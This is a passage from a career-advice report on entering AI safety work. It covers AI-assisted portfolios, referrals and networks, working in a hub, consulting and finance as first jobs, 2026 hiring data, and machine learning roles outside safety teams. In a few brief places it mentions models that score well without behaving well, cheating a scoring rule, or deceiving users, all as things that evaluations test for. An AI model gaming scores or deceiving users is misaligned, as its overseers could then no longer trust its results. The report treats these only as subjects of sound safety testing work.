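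Ziegler's case also fits Spence's condition that a signal should be easier for able people to acquire. Someone with his background could learn to reproduce those papers in six weeks, while someone who had never programmed might have needed two years. His success in the interview was therefore good evidence of ability, even though he had practised for it.

Olsson had joined OpenAI through an even more direct test. While considering leaving a neuroscience doctorate, she contacted a co-founder she knew slightly from MIT, then spent afternoons and evenings building software for one of the company's tools as a trial. Both of them expected that others could follow similar paths, but Olsson added "at least right now, in 2018".

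That qualification has turned out to be important. Ziegler's team had about six people and was growing. It had just advertised for a software engineer, with no machine learning experience required, because it had plenty of work such as building a website to collect training data. Applicants today compete with people who have followed the same advice, many of whom also have fellowships. Employers want more seniority than they did, and AI can do much of the routine engineering that the team needed in 2018. Reproducing a well-known algorithm now proves little about an applicant, since a model can do most of the work in an afternoon.

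His method has held up better than the specific material he studied. He found out what one team did every day, got a reading list from someone on it, and practised the team's work until he could do it under pressure. Someone copying him today might ask a team which of its recent results it trusts least, then spend six weeks trying to show that one of them is wrong.

### When AI can write the portfolio

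80,000 Hours advises people who can't find a good first job to spend 3 to 12 months learning a skill they can prove they have, for example through a course or a portfolio project. But AI makes the proof less convincing, because an employer can no longer tell from a tidy repository how much of it the applicant understood.

Spence's model shows when this is a serious problem. In his example, a unit of education costs the less able 1 and the able 0.5, so the bar that separates them has to be between 1 and 2 units. Suppose the signal is a portfolio instead. If AI cuts everyone's costs by three quarters, to 0.25 and 0.125 per unit, a portfolio can still separate the two groups, but the bar has to be between 4 and 8 units, so applicants produce four times as much for the same result. If AI helps the less able so much that a unit costs both groups 0.25, no bar works, because any portfolio worth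 producing for one group is also worth producing for the other.

Small, well-defined projects probably now require close to the same effort from beginners and experts. A beginner with a good AI model can produce a working implementation or a readable literature summary that looks much like an expert's. The effort still seems to differ for projects that depend on choosing a good question or noticing a misleading result. When AI agents did the engineering on two unpublished machine learning questions, the original researchers still rejected the results. An applicant who could have explained the rejection would have demonstrated a skill that the agents' code did not.

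The length or polish of a portfolio is becoming a poor guide to ability. A project that other researchers have used for months is harder to fake, because they have had time to find its faults. Downloads have not risen to match the growth in AI-assisted coding, which also suggests that users are harder to come by than code.

Employers can respond by watching candidates work. They might let an applicant use AI on a short coding task, then ask her to explain her choices and find an error they have hidden in the code. This resembles the job more closely than a test that bans AI, and the interviewer can still see whether she understands the result. A trial of a week or two would reveal more, but applicants with full-time jobs may be unable to do one, and those with little savings may be unable to afford an unpaid one. Small organisations may find these tests and trials too expensive and rely more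 on referrals and on whether applicants have held fellowships or worked for well-known employers, which would make it harder for capable outsiders to get hired.

The software engineer can plan for this while she builds her first evaluation. She could publish the failed versions along with the one that worked, and include dated notes on why she made each change. She could also ask a researcher in the field to look for ways a model could score well without behaving well. AI could also write the notes, so they are mainly useful for preparing her to explain to an interviewer why she threw out the second version.

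## Networks, reputation and living in a hub

The engineer can explain to an interviewer why she threw out the second version of her evaluation only if she gets an interview, and a contact can help her get one. He might tell her about a job before it is advertised, or about one that never will be. 80,000 Hours warns that even the best organisations may not advertise some jobs. He might also tell the employer that she finishes what she starts. Even if he has no job to offer, he might need someone to build a test with, and the project would give them both work to show.

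Someone who met a job seeker once at a conference can tell her about a vacancy, but only someone who has seen her work can honestly vouch for it. She therefore needs many acquaintances and a few people who know her well.

### Acquaintances and job news

In 1973 the sociologist Mark Granovetter argued that acquaintances, or "weak ties", are more useful than close friends for finding work, because close friends mostly know the same people and hear the same news. His claim was hard to test for decades because people with many acquaintances also differ from other people in ability and effort.

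Between 2015 and 2019, LinkedIn randomly varied the contacts it suggested to more than 20 million members, so that some formed more weak ties and others more strong ones. This made a causal test of the theory possible. Wang and Uzzi (2022), commenting on the results in *Science*, noted that nobody had run such a test before.

Moderately weak ties helped people find jobs most. A new connection was most likely to lead to a job when the two people shared about ten contacts, and less likely when they shared fewer or more. When the researchers measured closeness by how often people exchanged messages, the weakest ties helped most. Simple correlations in the same data suggested instead that strong ties were more helpful.

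The researchers counted a connection as a success if, at least a year later, the member joined a company where the contact already worked. That doesn't show that the contact mentioned the job or recommended the member. The chance that any one new connection led to a job was also well below 1 per cent, so the engineer shouldn't expect much from meeting one person.

Weak ties produced more job applications than strong ties in industries that use a lot of software, and AI safety is probably more like those industries than others. But in a field of a few thousand people, two researchers in the same Berkeley office could easily share fifty contacts, so the moderately weak tie that would help one of them might be with someone outside the field, such as an engineer at a bank or an official at a standards body. Richard Ngo similarly argues in *The career and the community* that contacts outside effective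 altruism are worth more to the movement than further contacts inside it, because nobody else in the movement knows them.

### What a referral tells an employer

Referred applicants are more likely to get the job, even when their skills look similar to other applicants'. *You'd Be Perfect for This* (2013), a study of nine large firms in trucking, call centres and high technology, found that referred workers were 10 to 30 per cent less likely to quit than other workers. A later version of the study found that they were about as productive on most measures, though referred truck drivers had fewer accidents and referred staff at technology firms produced more patents.

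Such comparisons may understate how much an employer learns from a referral, because the outsiders who get hired are exceptional, as in the study of bankers. Government Executive's *Why Getting a Referral Is So Powerful In a Job Search* (2015) makes this point and reports an experiment by researchers at Harvard and Coursera in which referred workers did better in several ways.

In *What Do Employee Referral Programs Do?*, Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned referral programmes to stores in a European grocery chain (238 stores, according to their 2018 draft). The programmes cut staff turnover by 15 per cent. Referred workers stayed longer, but most of the reduction came from non-referred workers staying longer in stores with a programme. An employer whose turnover fell after it began hiring through referrals could easily overestimate how much the referred workers contributed.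 Larger bonuses brought in more referrals, but of lower quality, so a recommendation is less reliable when the person making it gains from it.

None of these studies covers safety research, where employers care more about judgement than about turnover. The study of high-technology firms is the closest, and its results are mixed.

### Whether a hub makes people better at their work

Contacts are easier to make in a hub, a city where many people in the field live. Being near others in the same field may also make people more productive. In *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors*, Moretti (2021) used data on 109,846 American inventors. The ten largest clusters held 69 per cent of the inventors in computer science. He concluded that when inventors moved to a larger cluster in their own field, the number and quality of their patents rose substantially. His main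 estimate implies that doubling the size of a cluster raises an inventor's output by about 5 per cent.

That conclusion now looks doubtful. In a comment on the paper, Wiebe (2026) found serious faults in the two tests meant to show cause and effect. One was supposed to rule out the possibility that promising inventors simply choose big clusters, but it didn't use the change in cluster size that an inventor experiences when she moves. The other had a coding error that mixed up data from different cities. With both corrected, neither test showed a clear effect. Clusters may still help inventors, because errors in the data about who moved could hide a real benefit.

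In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe adds that patent quality falls with cluster size when he measures it in a more standard way. Coefficient Giving had hired him to extend Moretti's study because the foundation relied on it as its main evidence on technology clusters when funding housing policy.

Other evidence for clusters has held up so far. In *Marshall meets Bartik*, Murata and Nakajima (2026) used differences in state income tax to predict where America's most productive inventors would move. They estimate that one more such arrival raises patenting by 6 per cent among inventors already in the area, and by 4 per cent among those who had never shared an employer or a patent with the newcomer. This suggests that useful knowledge passes between organisations, which shared offices are meant to encourage. However, the paper is a preprint, and it measures what existing residents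 gain, so the engineer can't use it to estimate how much she would gain by moving.

In *Learning by Working in Big Cities*, De la Roca and Puga (2017) followed 157,113 men in Spain as they changed jobs and cities. Working in a city twice as large raised a man's earnings by about 1.6 per cent when he arrived and by about 3.6 per cent after several years. Within the same broad type of job, men in big cities had not been much more able to begin with than men in smaller ones. They learned more while they were there, and the most able learned the most.

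The extra value of experience in a large city also lasted after workers moved away. If safety work is similar, someone could spend a few years in a hub early in her career and keep much of the benefit when she leaves. But the average gain from working in a large city is small, and the case for an AI safety hub depends more on who is there.

### The Bay Area, London and Washington

OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and much of the independent research community is across the bay in Berkeley, where people from different organisations share Constellation's workspace. The plan for the Generator Residency shows how a newcomer can use that workspace. Residents would spend their first few weeks meeting people and revising their project ideas, with mentors from groups such as METR and Redwood Research, before committing to a project. Someone working alone in another city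 might spend those weeks on a tool that a Berkeley team had already built.

London has Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. It also has a shared office for safety researchers, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA). People interested in both research and government benefit from having the two a short train ride apart.

Washington is mainly useful for policy work. Congress, the federal agencies and think tanks such as CSET are there, and their staff change jobs often, so a contact in one office may be in another a year later. An evaluation researcher would find fewer colleagues there than in Berkeley, but more people who might use her results.

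These cities don't suit every role equally, so the engineer should look at vacancies for the job she wants. She could count how many of a month's listings on the 80,000 Hours job board are in each city and how many allow remote work. The count will miss unadvertised jobs, which are probably easier to hear about in the hubs. She should also check what "remote" means in each listing, since some employers want people to live in a particular country or visit the office every month.

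Living in a hub can use up savings quickly. If Berkeley costs the engineer $4,500 a month instead of $3,000, her year of savings lasts only eight months, or seven if a deposit and the move cost another $4,500. A job there may pay more, but De la Roca and Puga note that higher housing prices tend to offset the higher pay in big cities. A funded programme makes a hub much easier to afford. The Generator Residency's organisers offered some residents three more months of stipend, office space and housing, or the option of continuing part-time from elsewhere.

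### Reputation in a small field

Reputations spread quickly in a field of a few thousand people, many of whom share offices. This saves employers time, because a manager who trusts an engineer's last supervisor can learn in a ten-minute call what might otherwise take a two-week trial.

When employers consult the same people, their hiring decisions depend on each other. Suppose five organisations each have a 20 per cent chance of hiring a candidate. If they judge her separately, she has a 67 per cent chance of at least one offer. If all five phone the same former supervisor and do whatever he advises, her chance stays at 20 per cent. A supportive supervisor could get her five offers, but one who disliked her could keep her out of most of the field. Employers may also mistake five people repeating the same story for five separate pieces of evidence. She can protect herself by working with more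 than one person who could give a reference, and by publishing work that strangers can judge.

Some associations help in one part of the field and hurt in another. 80,000 Hours warns that working for a politician will link a person to a single party. That may be very useful while the party is in power but a handicap after it loses. Someone who has worked at a frontier AI company knows how its models are built, but a regulator or campaign group may doubt her independence, particularly if she still owns shares in the company.

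Effective altruism has a similar effect. Many people in AI safety came through the movement, so knowing it well makes introductions easier. But an official who remembers the collapse of FTX, or simply dislikes the movement, may trust her less because of her ties to it. Hiding them would probably be worse, since in a small field someone is likely to mention them. If she hopes to work with people outside the movement, she should get some experience and references that they already respect.

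### The case against hiring through acquaintances

An employer who relies on referrals can miss most of the good candidates, even if referrals are informative. Suppose 200 people apply for a job and 20 of them have a referral. Half of the referred applicants could do the job well, compared with a tenth of the others. An employer who interviews only the referred group will meet 10 strong candidates and miss 18.

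Hiring through networks is more likely to miss people who can't afford to spend time in a hub. Someone who can afford four months in Berkeley without pay will meet more people than an equally good researcher who is supporting her parents in Manila, so the employer will hear about only the first. Immigration rules make this worse, because a visitor usually can't take a job without a work visa.

Hiring through friends can also make a team's views more alike. People who met through the same groups have often read the same essays, and they may all design tests for the same danger and overlook another. Ngo worried in *The career and the community* that effective altruists lacked the range of experience to notice some opportunities. For example, a country might be ready for a political campaign, but everyone who could have run it might already have left politics for a job the movement recommended.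 He noted that the movement selects people for taking moral arguments seriously, which does not guarantee good judgement about careers. He also doubted that the fifth-best applicant to a leading organisation was always much better than the sixth, although only one of them might get in.

Employers can reply that asking a trusted colleague is an easy way to avoid a bad hire. That is a good reason to listen to referrals, but not to ignore everyone else. If the other 180 applicants in the example each took a short work test, marking the tests at 20 minutes each would take 60 hours. That is a lot for a team of four, but leaving the post empty also sets the team back. Marking the tests without names would stop referrals from influencing the scores, and the employer could still call referees for the finalists.

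Travel grants solve part of the money problem. One project the Generator Residency's organisers suggested for residents was a fund that would pay for promising students and professionals to visit Constellation and LISA. Such grants wouldn't replace lost wages or pay for childcare, so they would help most with short visits. The fund would also need open applications, because it wouldn't widen the range of views if existing members chose only people they already knew.

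Ngo thought that if organisations favour insiders, people have a further reason to build careers in many places, so that the movement doesn't depend on a few employers. That may be right for the movement, but it does little to help an outsider who wants one of those jobs this year.

### Moving first or visiting first

Suppose the nonprofit had never made the engineer an offer, and she is thinking of leaving her job and moving to Berkeley to look for another. If she searched from home, her savings would last twelve months. With a 5 per cent chance of an offer each month, she would have a 46 per cent chance of finding a job in that time. In Berkeley her savings would last seven months, so she would need a monthly chance of about 8.4 per cent to be equally likely to find one.

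A three-week visit that costs $3,000 would use only one month of savings. It would have to raise her monthly chance from 5 to about 5.4 per cent. She could keep her salary by going during her annual leave.

80,000 Hours gives an example of a very successful visit, though it calls the case extreme. Elena, a student on a technical degree with little policy experience, wanted to work on AI or on preventing pandemics. She talked to everyone she could find in the field, then spent a summer holiday in Washington, sleeping on a friend's couch and having coffee with each person she had met. One of these meetings led to an internship in the executive branch, and by 21 she was working at the White House. It helped that few young people were eager to work on pandemics, while a newcomer to AI safety today has far more competition.

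The engineer should arrange most of her meetings before she books a flight. She could send each person a page about her evaluation and ask what would make its results more convincing. This would give them a reason to meet her and a small sample of her work. If two or three want to keep talking after she goes home, she could offer to help one with a project remotely for a few hours a week. That would give her a reference from someone in the hub while she kept her salary.

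Moving to Berkeley before finding a job makes more sense for someone who has the right to work there, has saved enough for a year at local prices, and is already getting interviews that require her to be in the city. It is also much safer for someone whose current employer will let her work from Berkeley while she looks.

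## Consulting, finance and big-tech jobs as a first step

People who aren't ready for direct work, or whose applications have failed, need a job where they can prepare. For many graduates of selective universities, the obvious choice is a large consultancy, bank or technology company. Half of Harvard's class of 2024 reported that they would start work in finance, technology or consulting, and 80,000 Hours cites similar figures for other elite universities. The Dutch journalist Simon van Teutem calls consulting, finance and law the "Bermuda triangle of talent" because so many able people disappear into them.

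### What these employers offer

A small charity that sees McKinsey on a CV knows that a demanding recruiter has already tested the applicant. Much of the credential's value therefore comes from being hired, so a summer internship may provide a good part of it. 80,000 Hours recommends these internships even to students who don't think consulting is their best option.

These employers also provide structured training. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *How AI is forcing the Big Four to rethink graduate training*, reports that the Big Four accountancy firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) train thousands of graduates every year, knowing that many will leave. Unlike the firms in Becker's model, the Big Four benefit from general training, because some leavers rise to senior posts at companies that become clients.

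Consulting pays well for a first job. McKinsey and Bain have been paying new American graduates a starting salary of $112,000, and they and Boston Consulting Group (BCG) will pay $120,000 from 2027, according to Realtid's *Trendbrottet*, a Swedish news report. Consultants also work with several industries, often alongside senior managers. Mint's *Boutique firms take on McKinsey, BCG and the Big Four* reports that over 40 per cent of students at leading Indian business schools prefer consulting, attracted by the pay, the brand and the chance to move into other industries later.

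### The case against consulting as a default

The fullest argument against these jobs is in *Before committing to management consulting, consider directly entering priority paths*, an older 80,000 Hours article for people focused on risks to the long-term future. Many of the people 80,000 Hours advised stopped looking for alternatives once they had a consulting offer. Some thought they needed consulting experience even though they already had doctorates from top programmes in relevant subjects. 80,000 Hours accepted that consulting builds good career capital, but guessed that someone with an offer from a top firm had at least a 65 per cent chance of finding something better by searching more widely.

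Its main reason was that the most useful jobs usually require specialised knowledge, while consultants learn about whatever their clients do. People it knew had learned about sewage companies and the IT systems of Japanese banks. A consultant can sample several industries but not the work she hopes to do in the long term, and 60-hour weeks leave little time to look into it. A research assistant at a think tank at least finds out whether she likes policy research.

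80,000 Hours compared strategy consulting with a job at a good nonprofit working on an important problem. It chose a nonprofit to make the comparison harder for its own side, because people often consider nonprofits the worst place to build career capital.

| | Strategy consulting | Good nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Connections | Impressive colleagues and a large alumni network, mostly in business | More people who know the problem or share her aims |
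| Knowledge | Clients' industries | The problem itself |
| Skills | Communication, problem-solving and professionalism, but usually no staff to manage for some years | Often early practice at managing volunteers or freelancers |
| Mentoring | Well-funded formal training | Depends on the team |
| Savings | High pay, though colleagues spend a lot | Lower pay |
| Credentials | Widely recognised sign of general ability | More convincing to employers in the field, but riskier if she achieves little |

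80,000 Hours concluded that consulting's only clear advantage was for saving money. It also thought consultants learn operations in the wrong setting, because they improve the systems of large organisations, while most of the employers it recommended had fewer than 50 staff and needed someone to set systems up. That objection is weaker for frontier AI companies, which are no longer small.

Consultants may also get poor feedback on whether their advice was good. Moshtagi and Kapoor, in *Management consulting is not a thin wrapper on intelligence*, argue that strategic advice is hard to judge even years later, because the result also depends on competitors, the economy and how well the client carries it out. They think consulting firms have an advantage from seeing hundreds of cases. A junior who leaves after two years has seen only a few and may never learn how they turned out, though her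 manager can tell her immediately if her analysis is flawed.

The comparison depends heavily on how good the nonprofit is. 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide warns that small nonprofits are more likely than small companies to be dysfunctional, because they can keep going as long as they have a good story for donors. A graduate choosing between McKinsey and a charity whose founder has never managed anyone might well learn more at McKinsey. Richard Ngo's point about contacts outside the movement also favours consulting, and 80,000 Hours accepted that a consultant might meet people who later take an interest in the problem.

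In the article, 80,000 Hours also drew on seven years of watching people it had advised. Several had taken prestigious corporate jobs and then returned to work with a direct impact. Most didn't seem to have more useful skills or be further ahead than people who had focused on impact throughout, though they weren't clearly worse off either. But the comparison was informal, and it left out people who never returned.

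If corporate jobs really bring no extra gain, the break-even formula rules them out on any impact horizon for someone who could do direct work instead. A graduate with no offer of direct work isn't giving any up, so the alternatives to compare are the other jobs she could get.

### When consulting makes sense

80,000 Hours guessed that consulting is the best option for perhaps 10 per cent of the people who could get these jobs. Together with the 65 per cent figure, this implies that up to a quarter of them have a better option but wouldn't find it. 80,000 Hours therefore advised people with a reasonable chance of a consulting offer to apply, and to apply elsewhere too.

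It described consulting as a better fit for practical people heading for operations or government than for researchers. It said consulting also made more sense for people in Europe, where there were fewer good technology startups, and for anyone likely to advance unusually fast. It advised people who had already spent two or three years in consulting to consider trying more direct work, since they probably had great career capital. It suggested that people in the top tenth of their cohort, and those who needed more savings, stay longer and choose projects involving AI or policy where possible.

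Applying to both consultancies and other places is awkward because consultancies often make offers around September, while many other employers and graduate schools decide between December and February. Internship recruiting has also moved earlier. Bloomberg's *McKinsey, Bain Rush to Hire College Interns Before Big Banks Do* (2026) reported that McKinsey would start looking for its 2027 summer interns in spring 2026 instead of June, and that Bain had followed. A student who wants to compare consulting with policy work should therefore try a policy internship well before her final year.

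### Finance and big tech

80,000 Hours thinks its objections to consulting apply even more strongly to investment banking, because bankers learn a narrower set of skills and meet a narrower range of people. It considers good hedge funds about as useful as consulting for career capital, with much higher potential earnings, so the main reason to choose finance is the money.

Donating part of a salary leaves less to save. A graduate on $120,000 might take home about $7,000 a month after tax. If she spends $3,000 a month, she will have saved $96,000 after two years, enough to live on for 32 months. If she spends $6,000, she will have saved $24,000, enough for four months. Giving away a tenth of her salary would cost her another $1,000 a month, before any tax relief. Her savings would then last 24 months if she spends $3,000 a month, and she would have no savings if she spends $6,000.

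That donation would be $12,000 a year, enough to pay one generalist at Kairos's starting salary for about six weeks. Donations are a much better reason to go into finance for someone who expects to earn several times as much and keep giving. 80,000 Hours says it has become less keen on earning to give, but thinks the case is stronger in global health and farm animal welfare, where money is scarcer.

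Banking also involves very long hours. 80,000 Hours cites a survey of 531 banking professionals by Wall Street Oasis, an online community for young people in finance. Analysts and associates averaged 74 hours a week, and 62 per cent said their hours had damaged relationships with family and friends. Respondents' average rating of their mental health was 8 before they started the job and 6.2 afterwards. But people unhappy with their hours had more reason to answer, and respondents rated their earlier mental health from memory.

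In a 2024 Deloitte survey, 17 per cent of employees in British finance and insurance had all three of its signs of burnout (exhaustion, reduced performance and mental detachment from work), compared with 12 per cent across all industries. The finance and insurance group includes insurance clerks and branch staff, so the survey is weak evidence about junior investment bankers. Still, someone who works 74 hours a week and can spare three more for AI safety would need over a year to do 200 hours of reading and meeting people, the upper end of what 80,000 Hours suggests before applying for jobs.

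General jobs in big tech vary more in how useful they are. 80,000 Hours prefers some of them to consulting, especially those that teach skills the field needs, such as information security. An engineer who spends two years protecting a cloud provider's servers can do similar work protecting a model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Two years adjusting a shopping site's layout would improve her programming, but AI can now do much of that work. Machine learning jobs raise separate questions because they may involve work on AI capabilities.

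### Small, growing organisations

For many people, 80,000 Hours would rather recommend a small, growing organisation that performs well. Employees there do whatever needs doing, can see the effects of their work sooner, and may get promoted faster. To illustrate the difference in promotion, 80,000 Hours starts with an established firm that has one manager for every five juniors. Managers stay for nine years and juniors for three, so there is a one in three chance that the manager leaves during a junior's time there. With five juniors competing for that opening, each has a one in 15 chance of promotion.

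If the firm doubles in size over those three years, it needs a second manager. 80,000 Hours also assumes a 25 per cent chance that the existing manager moves up to a new, higher tier.

| Openings per five juniors over three years | Static firm | Firm that doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Manager leaves | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| New posts from growth | 0 | 1 |
| Manager moves up | 0 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.33 | 1.58 |
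| Chance of promotion for each junior | 7% | 32% |

The calculation assumes that the firm never hires managers from outside and that only the original five juniors compete for the openings. Both assumptions are doubtful in a fast-growing firm. If it fills half the openings with experienced outsiders, each junior's chance falls to 16 per cent. A firm that doubles will also hire five more juniors, and if they compete on equal terms, the chance falls further to 8 per cent, hardly better than in the static firm. The new juniors would have less experience, though, so the original five would probably keep some of their advantage.

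A graduate also can't know which firms will double. If one in four of the small firms she might join doubles and the rest stay the same size, her chance of promotion on the original assumptions is about 13 per cent. That is still nearly double the chance in a firm that is certain to stay the same size, but this estimate leaves out the small firms that will close. The financial rewards vary even more. The hundredth employee at Dropbox made $10 million, while nearly three quarters of the founders in a study of mainly American venture-backed startups got nothing when their companies were sold or otherwise closed out.

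80,000 Hours says the main drawback of small organisations is that many are badly run. They usually offer less formal training, may run out of money, and may be unknown to future employers. Some people it advised learned faster in large organisations, where the work was more stable and the pace slower. Before accepting a job at a small organisation, a candidate should find out who would supervise her, how many months of funding it has, and why the last person in the post left.

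Among startups, 80,000 Hours particularly likes those that apply existing AI to real problems, because their staff learn to use AI without making the most advanced models more powerful. It still defends less conventional choices. The magician it once advised to pass up consulting never sold his television show, but he later helped build popular social media channels. He has since helped several AI risk nonprofits get tens of thousands of extra views for their videos. His case is encouraging for people considering communications work, but 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many others took similar risks and failed.

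### Entry-level hiring in 2026

AI may be making the usual first jobs harder to get. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, used American payroll records to compare workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations with more and less exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, these workers' employment fell by about 11 per cent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier, the gap was 15 per cent.

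Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks and in jobs that rely on textbook knowledge. Employment of experienced workers grew in jobs that depend more on what people learn through practice and mentoring.

Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. Critics objected as soon as the first version of the study appeared in August 2025 (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the gap remains when they leave out technology firms or adjust for rising interest rates and remote work. But it shrinks when they account for education, and some of the difference in trends began before generative AI was widely used. The gap is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. Other researchers have found similar effects on young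 workers in the United States and Britain, according to a policy brief from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute. But these effects began in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only in November of that year.

Hiring at the large firms is mixed. Ward-Brennan cites reports that the Big Four have cut their graduate intakes in Britain because of AI and a weaker economy. PwC's American chief executive says the firm is hiring fewer junior consultants and accountants and more data scientists (Stan, 2026, *PwC is hiring fewer consultants as AI reshapes the job*).

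The strategy firms are more optimistic about hiring. Bain's British office expected to hire 25 per cent more graduates this year than last, and BCG planned to hire about as many as last year or slightly more, according to City AM's *BCG, Bain and Alvarez to ramp up entry level hiring*. People Matters reports that McKinsey planned to expand its North American workforce by 12 per cent in 2026. In Germany, the consulting association BDU's survey of 76 firms, *Leichte Gehaltserhöhungen im Consultingmarkt für 2027 erwartet*, found that 71 per cent of the largest planned more entry-level posts for 2027, while 86 per cent planned more posts for experienced people.

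These are mostly plans, and a firm that wants good applicants has a reason to sound confident. Pay is better evidence because it costs the firms money. Poets&Quants (2026) reported in January that starting salaries in consulting had stayed largely unchanged for three years, as firms adjusted to the idea that demand could grow without a matching rise in staff. McKinsey, BCG and Bain have now announced an increase, which suggests that they still have to compete for graduates, partly with AI companies.

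The work is changing too, because AI can now do much of the research and slide-making that used to occupy juniors, according to e15's *Místo osmi týdnů celoroční zácvik*, a Czech news report. EY's American branch is adding 8 to 12 months of paid training to its eight-week internship, starting in its audit department, so that recruits can begin at a higher level. McKinsey has begun asking some candidates to use its internal AI tool during interviews, according to Fortune (2026).

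This could make consulting better or worse preparation. Moshtagi and Kapoor argue that clients pay for analysis, but also for judgement, for help getting rival managers to agree, and for a trusted firm to take responsibility for the result. Of these, AI has improved most at analysis. A junior who spends her first year in meetings where managers argue over a decision may learn more than her predecessors did, but one who mainly checks AI-written slides may learn less. An applicant can ask recent recruits what they did last week, since a recruiter's description may be out of date.

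### People who moved into AI safety

Rod Moshtagi, one of the essay's two authors, was a senior associate at PwC. He began the research for the essay during a summer 2026 fellowship at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, and is now a researcher at the Harvard Kennedy School. Knowing how consulting firms work was directly useful to him because he was studying AI's effect on them. Someone who wanted to analyse model evaluations would have gained much less from the same job.

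Apollo Research's operations manager, Joping Chai, had also worked in consulting. Consultants practise keeping projects on schedule and getting busy people to cooperate. Both skills are useful in operations, but we can't tell whether consulting helped Chai more than other earlier jobs did.

Bilal Chughtai programmed in an earlier job and used that skill directly in his interpretability research at Google DeepMind, although he needed further training first.

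Financial skills, which belong to hard ops, probably carry over most easily. Analytical skills may carry over less well than consultants expect. Lewis Bollard, who spent a year at Bain before going into animal welfare, told 80,000 Hours that he had mainly learned about particular business sectors. He thought someone who planned to manage a nonprofit could learn more from the job than he did.

Nobody seems to have compared people who came to AI safety from these employers with similar people who entered directly. A fair comparison would follow graduates who had both kinds of offer, including those who took the corporate job and never moved to safety work, and check what each group was doing five or ten years later. Without that evidence, a graduate with both offers can ask the safety organisation what job it would give her after two years in consulting. If it would be the same job, she should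 take it now unless she needs to save money first.

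## Machine learning jobs outside safety teams

A machine learning job teaches more of what a safety researcher needs than consulting does, but it may also help make AI more dangerous. The balance depends on the employer. Some companies build products on existing AI models. Large technology firms have research groups that develop new methods and train their own models. Frontier AI companies employ many people outside their safety teams, some of whom do capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer.

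### What people learn in each setting

Suppose the software engineer joins a startup that uses an existing model to summarise medical notes. She collects cases in which the model invented a diagnosis, turns them into a test, and checks that an automatic grader agrees with doctors. Testing a model for dangerous behaviour takes much the same skills. But if the startup rents its model from another company, she can't study its internals and will learn little about training one.

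Someone working in a large firm's research group might train models across hundreds of chips, work out why a training run failed, and remove components one at a time to see which caused an improvement. These skills would all be useful in safety research, but knowing the firm's own scheduling software would not. A year of small improvements to an advertising model would also teach them little about telling when a model is deceiving its users.

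Some of these groups are hard to tell apart from frontier companies. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a review updated in 2024, counts Meta among the four leading frontier companies and applies many of the same considerations to AI work at Apple, Amazon and Nvidia. What a group is trying to build is therefore a better guide than the firm's name to whether its work resembles a frontier company's.

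Few vacancies at the frontier companies are for research. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, classified the jobs these companies were advertising in early March. Research made up 12 per cent of open roles at Anthropic and 7 per cent at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31 and 28 per cent. OpenAI's 21 chip-development roles were 3 per cent of its total, which implies about 700 open roles, including about 50 in research. One advertisement can lead to several hires, so there may be more jobs than advertisements. Many of the sales roles are technical, but an engineer who helps customers use a model would learn roughly what she could learn at the medical startup.

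Anthropic was also recruiting people to build reinforcement learning environments, simulated settings in which a model practises tasks and gets a score. An environment needs a realistic task, tools for the model to use, and a scoring rule the model can't cheat. An evaluation needs the same three things, so building environments may be the capabilities skill that transfers best. It also advances capabilities very directly, because the company uses the environment to teach the model something new.

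The table gives a rough idea of what people can learn in each setting, though teams vary a lot.

| Skill | Company applying existing AI | Large firm's research group | Non-safety research at a frontier company | Short course or self-study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training at scale | Rarely | Often | At the largest scale | Small models only |
| Infrastructure | For serving users | For research and products | For training and serving | Very little |
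| Evaluation | A lot, on real tasks | Often on standard tests | A lot | Enough to build one |
| Experiment design | Some | A lot | A lot, with a project of her own | Depends on the mentor |

People disagree about whether frontier companies are good places to learn. 80,000 Hours thinks they are among the best places to learn about AI and the industry. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an EA Forum post, advises against joining one in any role. It describes the companies as chaotic, with high turnover and little direct mentoring, and adds that anyone they hire for machine learning research can probably already do good research elsewhere.

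The post gives no figures on turnover or mentoring, but its point about hiring is hard to dismiss. An engineer who can pass one of these interviews may not need two more years of preparation. A safety job may teach her nearly as much in those two years as a job outside safety would, so she should compare the two.

### What 80,000 Hours advises

80,000 Hours recommends working at frontier AI companies in roles that directly reduce risk, such as safety research, information security, some governance work, and writing the company's rules for releasing models safely. It advises people to avoid most other jobs there, including sales, fundraising, communications, and research on more powerful models, unless they trust the company's leadership enough to want the whole company to succeed.

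When Arden Koehler and 80,000 Hours (2024) published the revised review, they wrote that events over the previous year had made them more concerned about these jobs. OpenAI's board had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in late 2023, but he returned after staff threatened to leave. The following spring, several senior safety staff resigned, and OpenAI dissolved their team.

80,000 Hours' job board follows the same policy. It lists only safety, policy and security roles at Anthropic (39 roles), OpenAI (28) and Google DeepMind (28). If OpenAI still has about 700 vacancies, 80,000 Hours is recommending about 4 per cent of them.

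Its advice on taking a somewhat harmful job to do more good later is less definite. It advises caution because people can use this reasoning to justify unethical actions, and it suggests looking for career capital elsewhere first. But it doesn't rule such jobs out, and says career capital can matter more than direct impact for someone in a junior role.

### How the experts split

For part of its review, 80,000 Hours asked 22 people it considered well informed whether someone who wants to reduce AI risk should take roles that advance capabilities. It published the 11 replies in *Anonymous advice*. Five were broadly in favour, usually with conditions, and four were opposed or sceptical by default. The other two said it depends on the research, or defended safety research that also advances capabilities. One respondent seemed to refer to GPT-4 as a future model, so these opinions are probably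 more than three years old.

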